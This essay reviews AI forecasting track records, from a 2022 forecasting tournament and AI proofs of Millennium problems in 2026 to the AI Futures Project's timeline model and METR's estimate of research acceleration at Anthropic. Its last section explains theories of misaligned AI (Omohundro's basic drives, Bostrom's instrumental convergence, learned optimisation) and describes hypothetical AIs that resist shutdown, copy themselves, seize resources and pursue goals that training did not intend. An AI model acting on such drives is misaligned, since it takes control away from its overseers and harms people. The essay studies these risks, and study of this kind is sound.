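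A recent update does not always make a forecast more accurate, though. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses its author's January 2026 prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the author thought the prediction had failed, though on a closer look the case was less clear. The mathematician Daniel Litt made a similar bet in March 2025 and has since conceded it, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

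### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in the subjects concerned and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Besides estimating the chance of human extinction, they answered short-range questions, and 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four outcomes in AI:

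| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions, but the superforecasters did worse on AI. Their general forecasting skill did not make up for what they failed to expect about language models.

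Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much as the machines actually captured. So forecasters cannot correct their errors by assuming that all technology advances faster than people think.

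Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was no good evidence that it beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favours such rules. The rules would have helped little in forecasting Minerva's MATH score. In 2021, assuming no change would have given a forecast of 6.9 per cent for the next year, further from the actual score than the contestants' 12.7 per cent.

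### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for each solution. Mathematicians had solved only one by August 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a panel how likely AI was to solve one of the others, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts and 58 superforecasters took part in that round. The table shows the experts' answers, from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), and those of Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who worked on the study and explained his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

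| Deadline | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 80% |

On 8 September 2026, about a year after the survey, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. These equations describe how fluids move, and the model proved that they sometimes "blow up", meaning that they give a fluid infinite speed at some point. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company had certified the proof with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

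On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof. This one was about 17 million lines of Lean, and Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof-checking programs by the next day.

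Hardly anyone had expected it so soon. Days earlier, the central estimate on Metaculus for when someone would settle the Riemann hypothesis was 2035. About a month before that, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050, according to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026).

The panel's question is still formally open. As Mayland read it, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. That rules out 2027 for a proof announced in September 2026. Mayland gave 2027 a 2 per cent chance for this reason, and his low forecast will have been justified, even though an AI did solve a problem in the ordinary sense before the deadline. Murphy and colleagues found that many other panellists with low forecasts cited the same rule. The median forecast of 10 per cent therefore partly reflects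 the institute's procedures, and it would probably have been higher if the question had been only about the mathematics. Traders on Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, a prediction market with looser rules, at one point gave a 27 per cent chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

### How much a surprise can count against a forecast

Suppose for the moment that the panel's 10 per cent was a forecast about the mathematics alone. A single solution cannot show that this forecast was wrong, and Bayes' rule limits how strongly it can count against it. If a theory gave an event probability p and the event happened, no rival theory can have given it more than 100 per cent, so:

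likelihood ratio against the theory ≤ 1/p

If a theory gave an event a 10 per cent chance and the event happens, the odds on that theory against a rival can fall by a factor of at most 10. For a forecast of 20 per cent, the limit is 5. With most rivals, the fall is well short of the limit. Suppose someone was 80 per cent confident in a theory that gave the event a 10 per cent chance, and put the other 20 per cent on a rival that gave it 50 per cent. After the event, the odds on the first theory fall from 4:1 to 4:5, so confidence in it falls to 44 per cent. If the first theory had given the event a 20 per cent chance, confidence in it would have fallen only to 62 per cent. Anyone can invent a theory after the event that would have made it certain, whatever the outcome, so such a theory deserves a very low prior.

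The solution is somewhat more surprising because it came in the first year. If the panellists had spread their 10 per cent evenly over the period to the end of 2027, they would have given between 4 and 5 per cent to a solution in that year, and the limit would rise to a little over 20.

One surprise can be close to decisive only if the forecast was extremely confident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a user who asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. Claude answered 0.05 per cent and called anything above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. An outcome given a 0.05 per cent chance can shift the odds against the forecast by a factor of up to 2,000, so even someone who had trusted the forecast a great deal should have stopped trusting it.

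Repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence than a single error, because likelihood ratios multiply and bad luck should produce errors in both directions. How much stronger depends on whether the errors are independent, as the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament show. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four, and the experts' about 1 in 500, which is 65 times as high. But the same advances in language models contributed to all four. If the outcomes were bound to all happen or all fail together, each group's probability for all four would be roughly its olympiad figure, 2.3 per cent for the superforecasters and 8.6 per cent for the experts, a ratio of about 4. The strength of the evidence for the experts' view of AI probably lies between these two ratios.

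The errors of 2021, 2022, 2025 and 2026 are less closely linked, since they involved different tasks and mostly different forecasters. Suppose someone in 2021 gave a 10 per cent chance that forecasters systematically underestimate AI in mathematics, and that each of the four errors was three times as likely if they do as if they don't. Treating the errors as independent gives a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, which raises the probability from 10 to 90 per cent. The true figure would be lower, because forecasters read each other's work and share assumptions.

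A fair count also includes accurate forecasts and overly bold ones, which people remember less. Steinhardt's 2022 predictions and the FrontierMath median were about right. *2025 in AI predictions* records a 60 per cent forecast that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, but none did. Even so, the large misses by groups of forecasters were nearly all in the same direction, which luck is unlikely to explain.

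### What the forecasters got wrong

Some of the error about the Riemann hypothesis came from stale forecasts. Many people enter a prediction on Metaculus and never update it. Mowshowitz notes that the site's estimate was still in the 2040s in July 2026, and thinks an up-to-date estimate in November would have been somewhat earlier than 2035 but still far from 2026. Some of these questions also had few forecasters. In late 2025, a Metaculus question about the remaining Millennium problems had 21, whose estimate for the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059. But Tao's and Claude's estimates were recent, so stale forecasts cannot be the main explanation for the error.

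The choice of reference class mattered more. Many panellists with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of at least one within t years is:

1 − e^(−t/25)

Counting from the survey, this gives 9 per cent by the end of 2027, 19 per cent by 2030 and 46 per cent by 2040. The panel's medians were 10, 20 and 60 per cent. For the first two dates, the median expert was hardly more optimistic about AI than the record of human mathematicians alone would suggest, though the match may be a coincidence, since the panellists used many different arguments. Mayland thought the record was even less encouraging, because the problems had been open for about a century on average. Either way, the reference class consists of attempts by people, so it provides little evidence about a solver that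 works differently.

Panellists with high forecasts compared the Millennium problems with tests that AI was already passing, such as the olympiad. One mathematician on the panel replied that olympiad problems take an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. The objection was reasonable in 2025, when models were still solving fewer than 10 per cent of the hardest FrontierMath problems. To decide whether the Millennium problems were comparable to those tests, a forecaster needed a theory of what makes mathematics hard for AI.

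The sceptics on the panel did have such a theory. They held that language models recombine techniques they have already seen, that the Millennium problems require new concepts, and that AI would therefore need a different design to solve them. The Navier–Stokes proof contradicts only part of this. The model used an approach called forcing, which the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Alpöge and a colleague, Tristan Buckmaster, had just used a similar method on a related problem. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted the method, which OpenAI denied. Whichever account is right, the sceptics could still say that AI recombines known techniques, and their mistake would then have been to assume that this problem required new concepts.

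The Riemann proof is harder to reconcile with the theory. In the letter Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes combining two different ideas, one of them new and shocking, and then trying to carry them over to the real problem. He says he guided the work to the right starting point and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The sceptics could still argue that AI needs an expert to choose the direction, but they could no longer argue that it is incapable of original contributions. Both companies used unreleased models, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the sceptics were right that a different design was needed.

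The theory and the reference class both rested on the assumption that problems which are very hard for people would be very hard for AI. Mayland had warned himself against this, citing Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks which are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. He also gave much weight to a remark in January 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within a year and a half. Other panellists dismissed such claims because companies have an interest in making them. That is usually sensible, but Hassabis's date was only about two months too early, although a different company solved the problem.

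### Were the problems easier than people thought?

Some people responded to the Riemann proof by saying that if AI solved the problem sooner than expected, perhaps the problem was easier than expected. If so, the proof is weaker evidence about how capable AI has become. The same explanation could apply to the first Millennium result, because with six problems open, AI will tend to solve first the one that happens to suit it best. A forecaster who gives each problem an independent 3.7 per cent chance of being solved by 2030 should give a 20 per cent chance that at least one will be.

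That explanation works less well for two problems solved in three months. Treating the problems as independent, the same forecaster would have given less than 2 per cent to two or more solutions by 2030. A careful forecaster would have given a higher figure, because an AI that can solve one problem is more likely to be able to solve another. But that is also a reason to expect more from AI after the first solution, yet the Metaculus estimate for the Riemann hypothesis was still 2035 ten weeks later. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky also argued that the Riemann hypothesis differs from earlier successes because people had named it in advance as a warning sign, so nobody can say that they picked it out afterwards.

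Independent evidence about the problem's difficulty is mixed. A list of open problems from the American Institute of Mathematics classes the Lindelöf hypothesis, which follows from the Riemann hypothesis, as beyond current methods and likely to need new ideas. Alpöge says that the proof uses far more mathematics than he had imagined as a student. But he also expects others to simplify it enormously, perhaps immediately, so its 17 million lines do not show that a short proof was out of reach.

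Even if the problem was easier than mathematicians believed, the forecasts were still wrong, because a forecast of when AI will solve a problem depends on the problem's difficulty as well as the AI's ability. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, granted that the problem may have been easier than expected, but replied that much more efficient ways to build AI might then also be easier to find than expected. This is a fair warning, but alone it only widens the uncertainty. Making cheap hydrogen proved harder than expected, and the Riemann proof doesn't show whether AI research will be easier or harder than expected.

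Mathematics also has an advantage over many tasks in that a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Panellists with high forecasts mentioned this in 2025. It gives some reason to expect similar surprises in other work that a computer can check, such as programming, but much less reason to expect them where nobody can check the answer quickly.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. Within a week of the Riemann announcement, the price on a prediction market implied a better than even chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028. The week before, it had implied 5 per cent. A move from 5 to 50 per cent requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19. Mowshowitz thought the old price was too low but the new one was an overreaction. If AI first solves the problems that suit it best, the remaining ones will tend to be harder for it, so forecasters should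 not assume that they overestimated the difficulty of P versus NP as much as they overestimated that of the Riemann hypothesis.

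## The AI Futures Project's timeline model and its revisions

People who forecast AI in mathematics mostly gave a date or a probability and a few reasons, so it is hard to tell which assumption caused their errors. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has published a mathematical model of AI progress whose assumptions readers can change. Since April 2025 its members have moved their predicted dates later, then earlier, by years each time, and have explained most of the changes as they made them.

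*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research during 2027 and then builds a superintelligence. The scenario draws on trends, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but many readers took the title as a firm prediction. The authors' medians were somewhat later because they gave a lot of probability to the years after 2027.

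On 31 December 2025 the group released the AI Futures Model, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had. The main reason was that the authors now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. Their milestone was an *automated coder*, an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. During 2026 the medians of two of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved earlier again:

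| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November 2026 the forecasters turned to a more demanding milestone, a *superhuman AI researcher*. This is roughly the point when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. They all thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

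### How the model works

The model's original yardstick comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly programming, and then have an AI attempt them. They fit a curve to the chance p that the AI succeeds at a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

An AI's *time horizon*, h, is the length of task it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The number b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. The newsletter Understanding AI lists horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

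The model relates the time horizon to *effective compute*, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a developer uses four times as much computation, with methods that need a third as much for the same result, effective compute grows twelvefold. A forecaster chooses the horizon that an automated coder would need, and the model calculates how much effective compute that requires and when a company will have it.

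The growth of effective compute depends partly on AI itself. As AI takes over coding, researchers can test more ideas and improve the software faster, which produces AI that is even better at coding. Later, AI also takes over choosing experiments, a skill the AI Futures Project calls research taste. The need for computing power to run experiments works against this feedback, and so does the growing difficulty of finding each improvement. The project has to estimate the strength of these effects, largely by judgement, and small differences between estimates compound.

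### Noise in the time horizons

The seven-month doubling time for horizons comes from a 2025 METR paper. The post *METR Time Horizons* put the recent doubling time at 3.5 months and offered several interpretations. The faster pace might be temporary, or AI might eventually pass all the tests without being generally capable.

Individual horizon measurements are very uncertain. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could already do nearly all the tasks. Its top is four doublings above its bottom, which is sixteen months of progress if horizons double every four months.

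The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on easy-to-check programming tasks are about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. The forecaster who wrote it had expected a ratio of about 4. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, horizons seem to be two or three times shorter than on METR's. More testing would narrow METR's confidence interval but would not show which of these horizons matters for automating a company's work. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a review for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that such capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

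New data explain only part of the April revision. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) adopted a new version of METR's measurements and added three recent models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. But Kokotajlo also reduced the 80 per cent time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, although no measurement of that model could have shown that one year was enough. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate, which is about a third of the change in his median.

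### The dispute over an accelerating curve

The blogger titotal criticised the structure of the model behind *AI 2027* in June 2025. In one version of it, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, all the doublings together take:

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + ... = 10T

So if T is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months, whether it starts at an hour or a second. titotal objected that this made AI's current ability almost irrelevant to the forecast, and that the authors had little evidence for such a curve. He also found that a graph they had shared did not match their model.

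The AI Futures Project accepted that the graph was wrong but defended acceleration. Someone who can carry out a one-year project already has most of the skills for a two-year one, so later doublings of the time horizon may need less new ability than earlier ones. And an AI that could do everything people can, however long it took, would have an infinite time horizon. These are good reasons to take acceleration seriously, but they don't support any particular rate, and the forecast date depends heavily on the rate.

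By August 2026 the authors agreed that the method had "huge weaknesses". They did not know what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and experts still disagreed strongly about how much the trend would accelerate. So they looked for measures that depended less on these questions.

### Grading the scenario

The group also used the scenario as a forecasting tool by comparing actual progress with the progress it had described. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace of progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue exceeded the prediction,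 reaching about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

The overall grade depended on how the authors combined the results: averaging the individual predictions gave 75 per cent, while taking their median gave 84 per cent. The authors preferred to average by category because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. Time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the mistaken graph. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check of the predictions for mid-2025, judged that events were only about a month behind.

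One critic pointed out that benchmark scores and data centres had raised the grade, while the speed-up of AI research was, by the group's own estimate, only 17 per cent of what it had predicted. A member of the group replied that revenue, which is closer to real usefulness, had since exceeded the scenario's forecast. The reply is reasonable, but the research speed-up matters most because it is why superintelligence arrives quickly in the scenario. Outsiders had little data on the size of that speed-up. In August the group raised its overall grade to between 70 and 90 per cent.

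### The three-parameter version

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, proposed a simpler calculation based on coding *uplift*, the number of times faster that programmers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is now u, an automated coder needs U, and the gain doubles every d months, the wait is:

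months = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The gain (uplift minus 1) must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

| Assumption | Wait in months | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 | May 2028 |
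| Gain doubles every 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |
| Current uplift is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Automated coder needs 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

A large error in the required uplift changes the result only slightly, which is an advantage over using time horizons. The result is much more sensitive to the doubling time, and the evidence for that came from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Their reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened this to about 3.6 months because Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, was well above the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

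The AI Futures Project acknowledged that staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but argued that this would not affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration was growing. That is right if people always exaggerate the gain in the same proportion. But the first gain was so small that a modest error in it changes the doubling time substantially. If the earlier uplift was really 1.5, the gain grew only sixfold and the corrected doubling time is 5 months instead of 3.6, which alone moves the forecast date by six months.

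Other evidence on current uplift varied widely. A METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In July, METR (2026) calculated that researchers at Anthropic were getting more than twice as much done, based on the company merging eight times as much code per day as before and assuming that each line was as useful as earlier lines.

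### When three methods agree

By August the authors had three ways to estimate how capable an automated coder must be, based on time horizons, coding uplift and the leading company's revenue. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three gave similar dates. The authors called this "a somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness but stressed that they were still very uncertain. The agreement also made Kokotajlo slightly more confident in his own forecast.

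However, each method set only the level of ability that an automated coder needs, and the same model then calculated how fast effective compute would grow and how much AI would speed up that growth. If the model underestimated the speed-up, all three dates would be too late. Kokotajlo also chose the inputs for all three methods. The authors said they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admitted that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

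Agreement among the methods can prove little in such a case. Suppose the shared part of the model typically puts the date wrong by 12 months, and each of the three methods adds a separate error of about 6 months. One method alone would typically be wrong by √(12² + 6²), or 13.4 months. Averaging all three would reduce this only to √(12² + 6²/3), or 12.5 months. Yet the three dates would usually fall within ten months of each other, because the shared error moves them all by the same amount. Close agreement would suggest that the separate errors were small, but it would give no indication of the shared error's size.

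### METR's estimate and the return to 2027

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of this acceleration. If the causes multiply, AI contributed a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

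Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrived at a speed-up of 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and compared it with the forecasts they had made less than three months earlier. Even in Kokotajlo's model, the group's most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November had a probability of less than 4 per cent.

A 1.7-fold speed-up implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, using a twofold speed-up as its example. Effective compute grows through extra training computation and better software. If each normally contributes half the growth and AI speeds up only the software, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, the rate of software progress rises with the square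 root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's own range for the labour increase is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because researchers find the easy improvements first. Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12, though she treats the close match with caution.

By the same arithmetic, an overall speed-up of 1.7 corresponds to a software speed-up of about 2.4. *AI 2027* had predicted a software speed-up of 1.9 by the end of 2026. Lifland and his colleagues therefore now judged AI's contribution to be five months ahead of the scenario, although in August they had judged events to be running behind it.

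They then tried several new forecasting methods. Simple extrapolations gave dates for a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also ran the existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI's speed-up had reached 1.7 by November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because that implied slower growth between the two dates.

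This filtering assumes that the model was right about how AI speeds up research and that only its inputs were wrong. The authors had not worked out why the model failed, and called their attempts to explain the failure highly preliminary. If its structure was at fault, the few simulated futures that matched November may have done so for the wrong reason, and what happens next in them is a poor guide. The new methods also relied heavily on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about its own work, so their rough agreement has the same weakness as the agreement in August.

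In August, Lifland had made his forecast later than the model's output to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had made the same adjustment to the *AI 2027* model and thought it had worked well. This time the model had apparently predicted progress that was too slow, so the adjustment made his forecast worse. He was right to expect errors, but he could not infer their direction from the error in the earlier model.

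### How much the estimate can bear

METR was better placed than most outsiders to make this estimate. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it access and free use of their models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

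The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. That might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

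The data also fit more than one explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter replotted METR's graph and found that a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, matched it quite well. On Anthropic's own figures, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend, while the later Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it. Todd suggested in the spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that a jump might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic cannot keep repeating. METR rejects the idea that there was *only* a jump, but a jump followed by moderate acceleration would imply a later date than a lasting doubling of the pace.

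METR's estimate of AI's share is even less certain. METR called the 80 per cent figure a guess and thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If AI's share were 40 per cent instead of 80, AI would have contributed a factor of 2^0.4, or about 1.3. An overall acceleration of 1.4 with an 80 per cent share also gives about 1.3. A factor of 1.3 would have been much less surprising under Kokotajlo's model.

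Anthropic's view gives the estimate some support. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR and Anthropic were looking at much of the same data, so their agreement is less reassuring than a separate measurement would be.

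All this weakens the November surprise as evidence against the August model. If the speed-up were known to be at least 1.7, that would favour a rival theory that had given this a 50 per cent chance over Kokotajlo's model, which gave it 4 per cent, by a factor of 12.5. But people know only that METR estimated it. Suppose, using invented figures, that METR would report a speed-up of at least 1.7 80 per cent of the time if the true speed-up were that large, and 15 per cent of the time if it were smaller. The report then had about an 18 per cent chance under Kokotajlo's model and a 48 per cent chance under the rival, a ratio of only 2.7. Any realistic allowance for error in METR's estimate would bring the ratio below 12.5.

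In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He complains that many people reacted strongly to METR only because they had ignored months of similar statements from the companies. He also warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027, since small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the date.

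## Theories of misaligned AI written before large language models

The AI Futures Project's model forecasts when AI will be able to do research without people, but not what such an AI would try to achieve. The best-known theory on that subject predicts that a sufficiently capable AI will tend to protect itself and gather resources, whatever its purpose, and will harm people in doing so unless its developers prevent it. The theory's main versions date from 2007 to 2019, before GPT-3 showed how much a model could learn by predicting text. People still use the theory to forecast how future AI will behave, although developers now build AI very differently from how most of the theorists expected.

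### Drives that follow from almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" would have certain drives, meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He argued that, even without malice or fear of death, the robot would try to break into other machines, copy itself, steal resources and stop anyone from switching it off, since it can't play chess when it is off.

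Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. He argued that such a system would improve its own software, because it would then perform better for the rest of its existence. But a careless change could alter its goal, so the system would first write the goal down as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. It would also remove inconsistencies from its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, could drive in circles for ever, using up fuel and gaining nothing. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that nobody can exploit in this way behaves as if it were maximising its expected utility. Omohundro concluded that such an agent would try to keep its utility function unchanged, stay switched on and acquire more energy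 and matter, since these help with almost any goal.

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) claimed that drives such as self-protection would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design", whether built from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. But the argument assumed a system that acts in the world, can rewrite itself and ends up with an explicit utility function. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves it searches. This is correct for ordinary chess programs, which consider only legal moves and so cannot choose to guard their power cables, however fast their computers are. "Of any design" was therefore too strong. The objection is much weaker against a system that can send emails and run code.

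### Intelligence without human goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) divided the argument into two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* is that an AI with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, so a system could understand human morality perfectly and still care only about calculating the digits of pi. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that a few intermediate goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

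An AI with even a modest final goal might seek unlimited resources. Bostrom imagined one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to recount them, becoming very slightly more certain each time. It would never have a reason to stop if nothing else mattered to it and using resources had no downside for it.

Bostrom qualified his claims in ways that people often leave out. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and he noted that it does not make every combination of intelligence and goals easy to build. He also noted that agents with equally powerful rivals might not find it worthwhile to expand. But he did predict that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with "a human-like set of values and dispositions".

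### Trained systems with aims of their own

Omohundro and Bostrom said little about how training might give an AI the wrong goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) addressed that question in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They defined an *optimiser* as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search. Training is a search for a model that scores well on the developers' objective. The model it finds might also be an optimiser, and its objective might differ from the developers'.

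In one example, developers train an AI to reach the door in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. An AI that seeks doors and an AI that seeks red things will behave identically in training. If the developers then put the AI in a maze with a blue door and some red objects, it may skilfully navigate to a red object instead of the door. This is a case of underdetermination, because the training data fit both aims.

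Hubinger and his colleagues expected training to produce optimisers more often when tasks were more varied. They supposed that training would maximise the total search effort that goes into each task:

(P − f(x)) / N + x

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) uses a toy model that gives a reason to expect more optimisers, meaning trained models that do their own searching for solutions, as developers train AI on a wider range of work. In the toy model, a fixed amount of training effort, P, is available for N tasks that each need a different approach. Producing a model that spends effort x searching on each task takes f(x) of the training effort, and the rest is divided among the tasks, so the total effort per task is (P − f(x))/N + x. If f(x) = x², this total is greatest when x = N/2, so a model trained on 4 tasks would do 2 units of searching on each task, and a model trained on 40 would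 do 20.

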